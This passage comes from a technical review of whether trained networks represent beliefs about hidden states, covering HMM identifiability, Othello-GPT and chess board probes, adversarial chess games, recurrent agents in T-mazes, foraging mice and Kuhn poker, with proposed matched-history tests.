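The two models' scores were indistinguishable before the first switch in each document. This supports Jerpelea's view that the gap of 0.08 comes from knowledge of the transitions. If the ring model had scored higher only because the test documents resembled its training text, it should have had an advantage from the start. But the paper goes slightly too far in calling the ring useless to an ideal observer at this stage. The observer cannot tell whether a switch has happened yet, so the ring still affects its belief a little.

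It is hard to judge whether 0.08 is large without one more baseline. An experimenter could run the exact update on the ring documents with the control's transition probabilities, and measure how much of the true belief's variance the resulting belief explains. Matched pairs would test knowledge of the ring more directly. Suppose the recent text of two passages supports the values 3 and 7 equally, but the earlier text points to 2 in one passage and to 6 in the other. Under the ring, the first passage favours 3 and the second favours 7, while the control's rule gives neither value this advantage.

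A separate analysis gives clearer evidence that the model learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each of the eight values and looked for a circle. The first circle was misleading because activations just after a switch still carry traces of the previous value, which is always a neighbour. Jerpelea removed this problem by using only the text before the first switch. A circular pattern then explained 38% of the variance among the eight averages, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519. In the controls, the true order ranked near the middle. The analysis concerns how the model arranges the eight values, not its belief about them, and it includes no interventions.

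### Many HMMs for one process

All these experiments compare activations with beliefs about hidden states that the experimenter chose. Infinitely many HMMs can generate the same process, so success with one set of hidden states may seem arbitrary.

The running example shows why the choice often matters less than it seems. We can replace L and R with two new states that predict the future exactly as a 97% belief in L and a 97% belief in R do, respectively. With suitable transition and emission probabilities, the new HMM gives every string the same probability as the old one. The belief in its first state is (P(L) − 0.03)/0.94, so it is 0.471 instead of 0.473 after *aaaabbba*, and 0.979 instead of 0.950 after *abbbaaaa*. Because each belief is a linear function of the other, a linear probe can recover both equally well, and the same histories form matched pairs.

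*Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (Riechers and Elliott, 2025) explains when this works in general. It uses generalised HMMs, which calculate probabilities with the same matrix products as ordinary HMMs but may contain negative numbers, as long as no string has a negative probability. If a process has a finite model of this kind, its smallest one is unique apart from the choice of coordinates. To find the size of that model, one takes the vectors that histories can produce and ignores differences between them that no future observation could reveal.

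For any HMM that generates the process, a linear map converts the belief over its hidden states into the smallest model's vector. If the HMM is no larger than that model, the map is reversible, so a linear probe that can read one can also read the other. With three or more hidden states, R² can still depend on the choice of coordinates, because different coordinates weight the same errors differently. If the HMM is larger, it may have redundant states, like the two hidden states with identical futures described earlier. The objection applies to probes for such states, but not to a test that requires the two histories to have different futures.

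Two HMMs that look different can also be compared without matching their states. For HMMs with n states, it is enough to compare the probabilities of a short list of futures after a short list of histories, then repeat the comparison with one extra symbol before each future. Neither list needs more than n entries per model.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) tested the prediction that networks represent the smallest model of a process even when that model is not an ordinary HMM. Some processes have compact models that use the mathematics of quantum states, or a further generalisation of it, although the networks and data are conventional. Trained transformers and LSTMs matched the vectors of these compact models better than they matched the beliefs of ordinary Markov approximations. Because those approximations use only a limited number of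 past symbols, the result favours the full predictive vector over short-window summaries. It is weaker evidence against other exact descriptions of the process, since many of those would contain the same vector.

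## Othello and chess models

In most of the processes in the last section, even an ideal observer remains unsure of the hidden state. In a board game, the moves determine the board, but a model that sees only the moves still has to work out the board or rely on a simpler summary.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap at least one unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. All the trapped discs then change colour. Discs never move or leave the board, so the natural alternative to tracking the board is to record which squares have been played and by whom. This record identifies every empty square but gives the wrong colour for any disc that has changed colour an odd number of times.

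Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves to test whether it learned surface statistics or a model of the game. Most later work uses the version of their model, Othello-GPT, that was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Players in those games choose uniformly among the legal moves, so an ideal predictor assigns equal probability to every legal move and zero to illegal moves.

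### Two openings with different boards

In Othello, White starts on d4 and e5, Black starts on d5 and e4, and Black moves first. The table shows two openings that contain the same five moves.

| Move | First history | Disc that changes colour | Second history | Disc that changes colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Black | f5 | e5 | f5 | e5 |
| 2, White | d6 | d5 | f4 | e4 |
| 3, Black | c3 | d4 | c3 | d4 |
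| 4, White | f4 | e5 | d6 | e5 |
| 5, Black | f6 | e5 | f6 | e5 |

White's first move traps a black disc against the white disc on d4. Playing d6 captures d5, and playing f4 captures e4. Black's c3 then turns d4 black, so White's second move cannot capture the other disc.

Each player plays the same squares in both histories, and both histories end with f6 and leave Black with six discs and White with three. But d5 is white and e4 is black after the first history, and these colours are swapped after the second. White can play c4, d3 or f7 after both histories, f3 or g5 only after the first, and c6, e6 or g6 only after the second. An ideal predictor therefore gives probability 1/5 to each of five moves after the first history and 1/6 to each of six after the second. The total variation distance between these predictions is 1/2.

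Under random play the histories are almost equally probable, at 1 in 1,680 and 1 in 1,800. Their second-to-last moves differ, so a model that remembered only the last two moves could tell them apart. Adding f7 and then g5 to both makes their last three moves the same. The disc totals are still equal, and d5 and e4 still have opposite colours in the two histories.

An experimenter can use the Othello openings d3 c3 c4 and c4 c3 d3 as a same-belief pair. Both leave Black on c4, d3, d4, d5 and e4 and White on c3 and e5, and White's only legal moves are c5 and e3. The openings are mirror images, so they are equally probable, but they end in different moves.

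### Probes for the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues first tried to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, while the error of non-linear probes fell as low as 1.7%, as summarized in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). Li's team concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual objection that a non-linear probe might itself have computed the board.

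Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed that objection by relabelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on which colour that player has. Changing either fact alone changes the disc's colour, so the colour is the exclusive-or of the two, and a linear probe cannot compute it from separate directions for each fact. This problem does not arise for matched histories of equal length in which no one has had to pass, because the same player moves next after both and "mine" means the same colour in both.

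Garg measured how much of the board a predictor can get right without working out any captures. The predictors received three nested sets of facts about a square. The first contained only the square's position and the move number. The second added whether the square was among the last four moves, who had played it if so, and its distance from the latest move. The third added whether anyone had ever played the square, who, and how long ago. Garg tested these predictors, along with the probes on the released model, on 1,000 new random games.

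| Accuracy | Black, white or empty | Mine, theirs or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Position and move number | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Adding recent moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Adding who played the square | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The linear probe for black and white is less accurate than the record of who played each square, and adding the activations to that record does not improve a linear predictor of black and white. For "mine" and "theirs", adding the activations raises accuracy by 18 percentage points, and the linear probe closes 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. The placement record is wrong on about 19% of squares, and this probe on only 1.4%. Even if all the probe's errors fell on the squares where the record is wrong, the probe would be right on more than nine-tenths of them.

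The floor of 0.80 also overstates how well the record does on the difficult part of the task, because about half the squares are empty and the record identifies all of them. Its accuracy on occupied squares is only 0.64, and on the two squares that differ in the worked pair it can do no better than guessing. Garg's features for d5 are identical in both histories, as are those for e4, so any predictor that uses them must be right about each square in one history and wrong in the other. A set of such pairs therefore has a floor of exactly one-half on the squares that differ, which can be calculated without training a classifier.

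### Tournament games and random games

The training games make a large difference. Vafa and colleagues ran their compression and distinction tests on two models from the original study, one trained on championship games and one on random games. They also had each model play whole games while they replaced some of its moves with random legal ones.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% of moves replaced | Valid games, 10% replaced |
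|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

With no moves replaced, both models always produced valid games. Next-move accuracy and board probes had also shown little difference between them.

The tests put the championship model at the same disadvantage as the taxi models trained on shortest paths, because the test openings came from random games and strong players avoid many legal moves. This disadvantage does less to explain the results with replaced moves. A model that tracked the board could still have identified the legal moves after an unexpected move, but this one nearly always made an illegal move at some point when a tenth of its moves were replaced.

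The random-game model's high scores are also limited evidence that it tracks the board. The same-board pairs came from boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards must come from the first few moves. The distinction test used games of equal length that ended in different boards, but it did not match them on who had played which square. A model that kept only that record could have told most of those boards apart. Pairs like the one in the worked example would rule out this explanation.

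### A board or a bag of local rules

Othello-GPT might compute the board by applying the rules of the game move by move, or by combining many rules of thumb that each cover a few squares. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, favour the second account, although they could not rule out that the model also learned a single compact algorithm. One neuron they analysed activates when a4 was the last move and there are discs on b4 and c4, and it shifts the model's representation of b4, c4 and d4 towards "theirs", meaning owned by the player who just moved.

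By itself, this rule is sometimes wrong because it checks whether b4 and c4 are occupied but not who owns them. If the opponent owns both and d4 is empty, a move on a4 captures neither.

The worked pair separates a model that used only such rules from one that computed the exact board. The same rule can apply to the row through f4, e4 and d4 and to the column through d6, d5 and d4. When White plays f4, the rule marks e4 as white, which is correct only in the second history. When White plays d6, it marks d5 as white, which is correct only in the first. Such a model would end with both discs white after both histories, so those squares would not distinguish the histories. A more elaborate set of rules might also check the colour of d4 and get both boards right.

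The network's depth gives some reason to expect shortcuts, because an eight-layer transformer can perform only about eight steps in sequence and so cannot replay a fifty-move game one move at a time. A commenter on the post by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues makes the related argument that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do.

Singh, Wen and colleagues searched automatically for rule-like neurons. They fitted each neuron with a small decision tree, which makes a prediction from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions. The inputs were the owner of every square, the latest move and the discs that had just changed colour. In the sixth of the eight layers (layer 5, counting from zero), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

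To test whether the model used these neurons, the researchers chose two patterns of discs that each made the same move legal. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, then compared positions that contained only that pattern with positions that contained only the other. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 in positions with the targeted pattern and 0.031 in positions with the other. For squares outside the centre, it fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% and 0.8% of cases respectively. The neurons therefore have a fairly specific effect, but other parts of the network must also support the move, because it usually kept much of its probability.

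This evidence is compatible with a board representation. The trees take the board as input, and many of the rules they describe turn a board into legal moves. The heuristics account is a greater challenge to the earlier step, where the network works out who owns each disc. If the network uses local rules for this step, its belief tracking can succeed where those rules agree with the game and fail elsewhere. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that neural networks often work this way, with competence spread over fragments that are each reliable in their own area. Garg also warns that a baseline with approximate rules for captures would have a higher floor than the placement record.

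An average score on matched pairs could hide such failures. It would be more informative to group the pairs by what makes the boards differ, such as the length of the captured line or the number of times a disc has changed sides.

### Illegal moves

Most research on Othello-GPT examines how it represents a position. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied how its activations change when a game includes an illegal move. They tested moves onto occupied squares, moves onto empty squares that flip no discs, and moves that would have been legal only for the other player.

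Garg found that the model's highest-ranked move was legal in 99.94% of positions. But Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it assigns to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% near the end. So even when the model's top move is legal, its predictions can be somewhat wrong about which other moves are legal.

Linear probes on the activations could distinguish legal from illegal moves and one kind of violation from another. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next, compares this with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game, and checks for a change around the suspect move. The detector scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68% of the time. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active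 features, raised this to about 75%.

The detector did better on moves that trapped nothing (76%) than on moves onto occupied squares (60%). This difference is useful because a list of played squares is enough to identify a move onto an occupied square, while identifying a move that traps nothing usually requires the discs' colours as well. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the signals they found influence the model's play.

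The worked pair would give a cleaner test. White's g5 is legal after the first history and traps nothing after the second, while for e6 it is the reverse. An experimenter can add each move to each history and record the detector's score in all four cases:

effect of legality = ½ × [(g5 after second − g5 after first) + (e6 after first − e6 after second)].

If g5 is a surprising move in general, the first difference cancels that effect. If the second history leads to larger changes in the activations whatever move follows, that increases the first difference and decreases the second. The only effect left is a response to the combination of move and history, which, with these two histories, suggests that the model is responding to the board.

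### Editing the board

Probes show that the board can be decoded from the model's activations, but not that the model uses this information. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the activations until the probe decoded a different board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding a single vector for each changed square.

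Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose a target board and list its legal moves.
2. Change the activations so that they represent that board.
3. Compare the model's new predictions with the list.

Because these edits are additions, an experimenter can change several squares by adding several vectors.

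After a successful edit to the activations, the model's predictions follow the new board even though the list of moves is unchanged. This is good evidence that the model uses more than a record of placements. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because a large enough change along a direction may have effects that ordinary activity along it does not. Many edited boards also cannot be reached with the moves the model has seen.

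In the worked pair, the edit's target is a board that real play can reach. An experimenter would start from the first history, change d5 to black and e4 to white, and leave everything else alone. If the model uses the board, f3 and g5 should lose their probability, c6, e6 and g6 should gain it, and c4, d3 and f7 should fall only from 1/5 to 1/6. The experimenter can then compare the result with the model's predictions after the real second history.

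### Adversarial games in chess

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) casts doubt on whether a readable board always matters. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on chess, some on random games and others on games from chess databases or games between chess programs. They then had each model play Black against an opponent that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply. The models trained on the largest datasets chose a legal move at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games, but every model made illegal moves in some games against this opponent.

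The table gives the results for a model trained with ordinary next-token prediction on ten million random games. Each test game began from one of 1,000 openings in the training data.

| How White chose its moves | Games with an illegal reply |
|---|---|
| The legal move the model ranked highest | 17% |
| The legal move the model ranked lowest | 52% |
| The move that made the board probe least accurate | 54% |
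| A random legal move | 67% |
| The move that made an illegal reply most probable | 97% |

If the model chose its replies from the board that the probe reads, making that board less accurate should have been an effective attack, but it worked less well than random moves. In the models trained on the largest datasets, only 2% to 19% of the illegal replies to this attack would have been legal on the board the probe read.

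Balogh and Jelasity also calculated how a small change to the final activations would affect the board probe's error and the model's prediction error. The directions that affected the two errors were almost perpendicular. Training a model to report the board alongside its predictions hardly improved its play. They conclude that the probed board has little or no causal role in most of these models.

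That conclusion is convincing for the last layer, which is where their probes read. But the network may have used its board representation in earlier layers, leaving a copy in the last layer that nothing uses. The successful Othello edits changed earlier layers, so the two results do not contradict each other. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, also edited the board inside a chess model and used the effects to validate the board representation. An experimenter could settle the disagreement by applying matched edits at every layer of the same chess models and finding where the moves stop responding.

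The adversarial games also show how much a model's measured failure rate depends on the choice of histories. A model trained on 16 million human games looked more reliable than the others, but its failure rate under the strongest attack rose from 38% to 86% when games began after 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening. Matched histories drawn only from common openings would probably have missed this weakness. Adversarial histories, however, provide little evidence of how often it affects ordinary games.

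### When the rules are uncertain

When every game follows the same rules, the moves so far determine the Othello board, so the correct belief about it is always certain. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, introduced uncertainty by training transformers on a mixture of games with different rules. One model was trained on equal numbers of ordinary Othello games and games of a variant called NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. The model received no label identifying which rules a game followed.

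The same list of moves can lead to different boards in ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, so a good predictor has to weight each board by the probability of its game, which follows from Bayes' rule. If a player chooses at random among eight legal moves in ordinary Othello or ten in NoMidFlip, a move that is legal in both has a probability of 1/8 in the first game and 1/10 in the second. Seeing that move multiplies the odds of ordinary Othello by 10/8. A move that is legal in only one game shows which game is being played.

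The worked pair cannot test this belief. No move in it traps more than one disc, so both games lead to the same boards and the odds stay even. A suitable pair needs one order of moves that traps three or more discs at once and another that does not. Every move must also be legal under both rules. The squares and players can then match while the probability of each game differs.

Chawla and colleagues trained probes to read this probability from the network's activations. They compared these probes with the raw-symbol control described earlier, a probe that works directly from the move played on each turn. This control is demanding because its input contains the whole history. Probes on the first four layers did no better than the control, but those from the fifth layer on did, with an accuracy of about 90%.

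The researchers then traced where the model decides between the games. Part of the fourth layer responds to squares whose owner would differ under the two rules, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes this signal on. To test these components, they measured how the model split its probability between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Pushing the components towards NoMidFlip lowered ordinary Othello's share from 0.48 to 0.01, and pushing them the other way raised it to 0.68. Pushing another head in the fifth layer had no effect. A probe can therefore read the model's belief about the rules, and that belief affects the model's predictions, which is stronger evidence for belief tracking than the probe score alone.

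The circuit matters only in rare cases. Disabling it reduced the total probability on legal moves from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. This change would barely show in an average over ordinary games, but it is easy to see in histories chosen because the two games allow different moves.

The boards share a representation across games. Chawla and colleagues found that a probe trained on one game could edit the model's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. They also trained a model on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled square names. The directions for the two boards looked unrelated, but a single rotation aligned them almost exactly, so the representation does not depend on the square names.

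The model did not track both boards in every mixture. In a variant called DelFlank, players have many more legal moves and captured discs disappear, so random games almost never stay legal in ordinary Othello for long. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello at the tenth move. On longer sequences that both games allow, a probe in the fifth layer read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. A perfect predictor would also treat these sequences as ordinary Othello and give the DelFlank board almost no weight, so the lower accuracy is not evidence against belief tracking.

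### Player skill in chess

Player skill is also a hidden variable in real chess games, and the moves do not fully determine it. A model can predict moves better if it estimates skill, since weak and strong players choose different moves in the same position. Karvonen trained a transformer to predict the text of real games one character at a time and found that it learned to represent the board and estimate skill. Adding a vector for high skill to its activations raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

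The higher win rate shows that this direction affects the quality of the model's moves. It does not show that the model updates a belief about skill correctly as evidence arrives. A matched pair for that purpose should lead to the same position but give different evidence about the players. Two openings do this:

- First history: 1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5 Qe7 4. Nc3 Nf6
- Second history: 1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5 Nf6 4. Nc3 Qe7

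White's queen on h5 threatens the pawn on f7. In the first history, Black defends the pawn with the queen. In the second, Black moves a knight instead, which allows White to take the pawn with checkmate. White overlooks the mate and leaves the queen where the knight can capture it, and Black overlooks the capture. Both histories contain the same moves by each side and the same characters, and they end in the same position, but the second is much more likely to come from beginners.

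The histories end in different moves, but an experimenter can make their endings match by adding 5. Qe2 d6 to both. A model that kept only the board and the recent moves would then make the same predictions after each, while one that also tracked skill should expect more mistakes after the second. Vafa and colleagues' compression test would count that difference as an error if it crossed the threshold, because the two boards are equal. But for games between real players, the correct hidden state includes more than the board.

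Chess databases record players' ratings, but few games will contain exactly these moves, so the true belief is hard to estimate from them. Games between chess programs are more convenient, because if an experimenter knows how often each opponent would choose each move, Bayes' rule gives the exact belief about which one is playing. Balogh and Jelasity note that Karvonen's training data included games in which the program Stockfish played White against opponents of varying strength. Suppose that, in positions where a move could allow mate in one, a weak opponent makes such a move 20% of the time and a strong one 1% of the time. One such blunder moves the belief from even odds to a 95% probability that the opponent is weak. Stockfish is unlikely to miss the mate, so these pairs would need smaller errors by Black that leave the later position unchanged.

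One more control is necessary because the second history is rare as well as informative about skill, and a model might become less certain after any strange sequence. An experimenter can check this with another pair of histories that reach the same position, one of which is unusual but contains no mistakes. The skill estimate should change much less there than after a missed checkmate. The experimenter should also compare predictions several moves later, in positions that offer both a strong move and a tempting error. If the model tracks skill, the missed checkmate should make it assign more probability to the error, while the unusual order of moves should not.

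## Agents in partially observed tasks and card games

The models in the last two sections predict sequences that something else produced. An agent helps produce its own history, because its actions affect both the hidden state and what it sees next. It also needs only the part of the belief that affects its reward, whereas a predictor has to keep whatever helps it predict future observations.

An agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, also affects which histories it encounters. In the Tiger problem, an agent that opens a door as soon as it has heard two more sounds from one side than the other never encounters a lead of three. A test with such a lead would show how the agent generalises, not how it normally works. Past actions can also take the place of memory. If a robot keeps to the left wall of a wide corridor after one cue and to the right wall after another, its current view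 shows which cue it received. An experimenter can rule this out by feeding the agent the same actions in both histories of a pair.

### A cue at the start of a corridor

The T-maze is a simple task that requires memory. An agent starts at one end of a corridor and sees a cue that shows whether a treasure lies up or down from the junction at the far end. After that, every square of the corridor looks the same. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) studies a version in which finding the treasure earns a reward of 4 and walking into a wall incurs a penalty of 0.1.

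After the cue and ten squares of corridor, the "up" and "down" histories share their last ten observations but imply opposite beliefs about where the treasure is. They still differ in how many times each observation appears, because each contains a different cue. An experimenter can match these counts by showing both cues in each history, in opposite orders, and letting the last cue decide where the treasure is. Some training episodes should show the same cue twice, because otherwise an agent could remember the first cue and do the opposite.

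The two histories also agree on the next observation and, by symmetry, on the value of every action. Walking on has the same value wherever the treasure is, and so does walking into a wall. The cue affects the values only at the junction, so an encoding that preserved only the current action values could treat the histories as equal. A transformer could do this and still use the cue later, but a recurrent network could not. Equal action values therefore show that a difference is irrelevant to reward only if the values stay equal after every common continuation.

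In this maze the belief is always certain and depends only on the last cue, so remembering that cue is the same as tracking the belief. The running example is harder. Suppose the treasure is up in state L and down in state R, and the corridor shows one symbol at each step. If the agent reaches the junction after *aaaabbba*, the exact P(L) is 0.473 and it should turn down. After *abbbaaaa*, P(L) is 0.950 and it should turn up. An agent with the leaky count described earlier would turn up both times, because its estimate after the first history is 0.588. But the wrong turn reduces expected reward by only about 0.2, so training would do little to correct it.

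### Information in a recurrent memory

Lambrechts and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network to estimate the value of each action. They then estimated how many bits of information each network's memory contained about the exact belief (their mutual information). In a maze with a corridor length of 50, mutual information and reward rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. With a length of 100, the correlation was 0.53.

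Most of this information concerns the agent's position. The shorter maze has 102 possible states, from 51 positions and two treasure locations. If all are equally likely, the belief carries 6.67 bits, of which 5.67 concern the agent's position and one concerns the treasure's location. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum reward. But a network that stored the agent's position and did not retain the treasure's location would have 5.67 bits and still turn the wrong way half the time. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and since position can account for at most 5.67 of these, at least 0.8 bits must concern the treasure's location.

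The agent needs only the cue to choose its actions, because it can see when it has reached the junction. Position was also useful to the networks because they were trained to predict discounted reward. A reward counts for less the further away it is, so the correct prediction changes with every step along the corridor. The relevant part of the belief therefore depends on the training target as well as on the best policy.

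The maximum of this measure also depends on the policy. An agent that wanders near the start visits few positions, so its position is less uncertain and even a perfect memory would score low. Some of the rise in information during training could therefore occur because the histories changed. Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the measurement on histories from more random policies, including a completely random one. The information still rose during training, though it was lower when the actions were noisier.

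They also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. As training went on, the networks' memory held less information about these variables and more about the maze, and both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. This supports the view that agents keep mainly what affects reward. But with four extra variables, the memory still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. Matched histories would test that view more directly. An experimenter could keep the cue and change only the irrelevant readings, which should leave the action values unchanged.

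### Networks trained to predict reward

In the tasks of Hennig and colleagues, actions did not affect what happened, so the choice of policy could not change the histories. The networks were trained to predict a single number, while the belief covered 25 hidden states. Networks with only two units learned to predict reward accurately, but a linear map recovered much less of the belief from them than from larger networks. The task therefore does not require a belief-like code, and a negative result on a small network shows that it solved the task in a more economical way.

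In another of their tasks, rewards came in blocks of five trials, either all small or all large, with no cue to indicate which. The wait between trials resembles the corridor of the T-maze because the network observes nothing during it. Suppose two histories end with equally long waits, but the last reward was small in one and large in the other. These histories match on any window that fits within the wait, but they usually imply different beliefs about the block.

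In the network that Hennig and colleagues examined in detail, activity settled in a different place after each of the two reward sizes. The two places stayed distinct for all the waiting times in the training data but merged after longer waits, even though a wait without any signal gives no information about the size of the next reward. The result of a matched test on this network would therefore depend on the length of the wait, and a report of the test should include whether that length was within the training range.

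### Meta-trained agents

Meta-training gives a network a new task in every episode, such as predicting a coin with an unknown bias. The weights stay fixed during the episode, so the network has to keep what it learns about the coin in its memory. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) trained recurrent networks this way on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. The networks' predictions and rewards were almost identical to those of agents that used Bayes' rule and acted optimally.

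To compare the internal states, they tested whether each agent could simulate the other:

1. Run both agents on the same inputs and record their states.
2. Train a small network to map one agent's states to the other's.
3. Check that the mapped states are close to the real ones.
4. Check that the outputs computed from the mapped states are also correct.

Mapping the network's states to the optimal agent's worked well, but mapping in the other direction sometimes gave the wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need. For example, the optimal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, but the network may be in two different states, and a map from the optimal agent's state could not produce both. These histories are a same-belief pair, so an experimenter could use them to measure directly how much the order of the flips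 affects the network's state and predictions.

The study cannot distinguish belief tracking from counting, because nothing changes within an episode and simple totals therefore determine the belief, as they do for the unchanging source described earlier. These totals are the numbers of heads and tails for a coin, and the wins and losses on each arm for a bandit with win-or-lose payoffs. The comparison of states also has a problem, because in the bandit tasks the states of untrained networks often mapped to the optimal agent's about as well as those of trained networks did. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", the tendency of large random networks to preserve their inputs.

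### When to leave a foraging site

Order matters if rewards change during the task. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020) gave mice two ports, only one of which could supply water at any time. Each try at the active port delivered water with a fixed probability. It could also make the other port active, and the mouse then had to travel there to get more water.

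A single reward proves that the port was active on that try, which makes all earlier evidence irrelevant. The belief then depends only on the number of failures since that reward. The table gives the probability that the port will be active on the next try if each try at the active port has a 30% chance of causing a switch.

| Failures since the last reward | Rewards on 90% of tries at the active port | Rewards on 30% of tries |
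|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 3 | less than 0.01 | 0.13 |

In the setting with fewer rewards, the sequences *rrfff* and *rffrf*, where r is a reward and f is a failure, give probabilities of 0.13 and 0.43. Both contain two rewards and three failures, and both start with a reward and end with a failure. An animal that considered only its total rewards and failures would be equally likely to leave after either.

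The study's main alternative to the exact belief is a kind of leaky count that rises with each reward and decays with each failure. An animal that used it would stay longer after a run of rewards. Under the exact belief, *rf* and *rrrrrf* are a same-belief pair, so the extra rewards should make no difference. During the first three days of training, 18 mice tolerated more failures after more rewards, but this effect had disappeared by days 10 to 12.

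The timing of a single reward provides another test. Several failures before the reward should make a mouse leave sooner afterwards if it uses the leaky count, but should have no effect if it uses the belief. In a further experiment, 20 mice tolerated 0.2 more failures after the reward for each additional failure before it. Neither account predicts this small increase, and the leaky count predicts the opposite.

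These results are evidence against the leaky count, but a mouse could behave the same way by leaving after a fixed number of consecutive failures. The number of consecutive failures is a sufficient statistic, so no matched pair can separate it from the belief. Vertechi and colleagues also found that mice tolerated more failures when rewards were rarer, when switches were less likely or when a barrier made the trip longer. An agent that understood the task would do this, but so would one that had learned a suitable number for each setting by trial and error.

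Brain experiments give some evidence about the mechanism. When Vertechi and colleagues used light to silence the orbitofrontal cortex, the mice returned to the strategy of adding up rewards. Silencing the nearby anterior cingulate cortex made them leave later but did not disrupt the inference. For a similar task, *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024) proposes a model in which a recurrent network learns about the hidden state by predicting observations, and a separate system uses reward to learn which actions are best.

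### Public record and private card

Card games add an opponent who knows part of the hidden state and acts on it. In Kuhn poker, two players each receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, and the higher card wins. Suppose the opponent acts first, always bets with a king, never bets with a queen, and bluffs with a jack a third of the time.

The public record consists of the betting, which both players see. If the opponent bets, the meaning of that record depends on the agent's private card:

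- If the agent holds the queen, the opponent has the king or the jack. These were equally likely before the bet, and a king is three times as likely to bet, so the probability of a king is 3/4.
- If the agent holds the jack, the opponent has the king or the queen. They never bet a queen, so they must have the king.

The two histories match in their public record, so a model that treats them differently is using more than the betting. But the agent can see its own card, so this is little evidence about whether it makes inferences. A stricter pair keeps the agent's card the same and changes the betting. Before the opponent acts, an agent with the queen has a one-half chance of winning a showdown. That chance falls to a quarter if the opponent bets, and the agent is certain to win if the opponent checks (declines to bet), because an opponent with the king would have bet.

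These beliefs depend on the opponent's policy. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this includes what the opponent would have done with cards they don't have. A bet is strong evidence of a king only if the opponent would usually have checked with a jack. Under the usual stakes, each player puts in one chip at the start and a bet is one more chip, so a call risks one chip to win three. The table shows how the opponent's bluffing rate changes the decision for an agent with the queen.

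| Share of jacks the opponent bets | Probability of a king after a bet | Average gain from calling instead of folding, in chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 |
| One-fifth | 5/6 | −1/3 |
| One-third | 3/4 | 0 |
| One-half | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| All | 1/2 | +1 |

If the opponent's bluffing rate is one-third, calling and folding are equally good, so an agent's choice is not evidence of what it believes. Calling is better above that rate and folding is better below it, even with the same cards and bet. An experimenter therefore has to know what bluffing rate the agent expects, or let the agent learn about the opponent from earlier hands.

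If an opponent's bluffing rate never changes, the numbers of jacks they have bet and checked are enough to estimate it. If their style can change, matched pairs for counts become possible. Suppose the players show their cards after every hand. A loose opponent bets 80% of jacks, a tight one bets 20%, and the opponent has a 10% chance of changing style from one jack to the next. This is the running example, with *a* for a jack the opponent bet and *b* for a jack the opponent checked.

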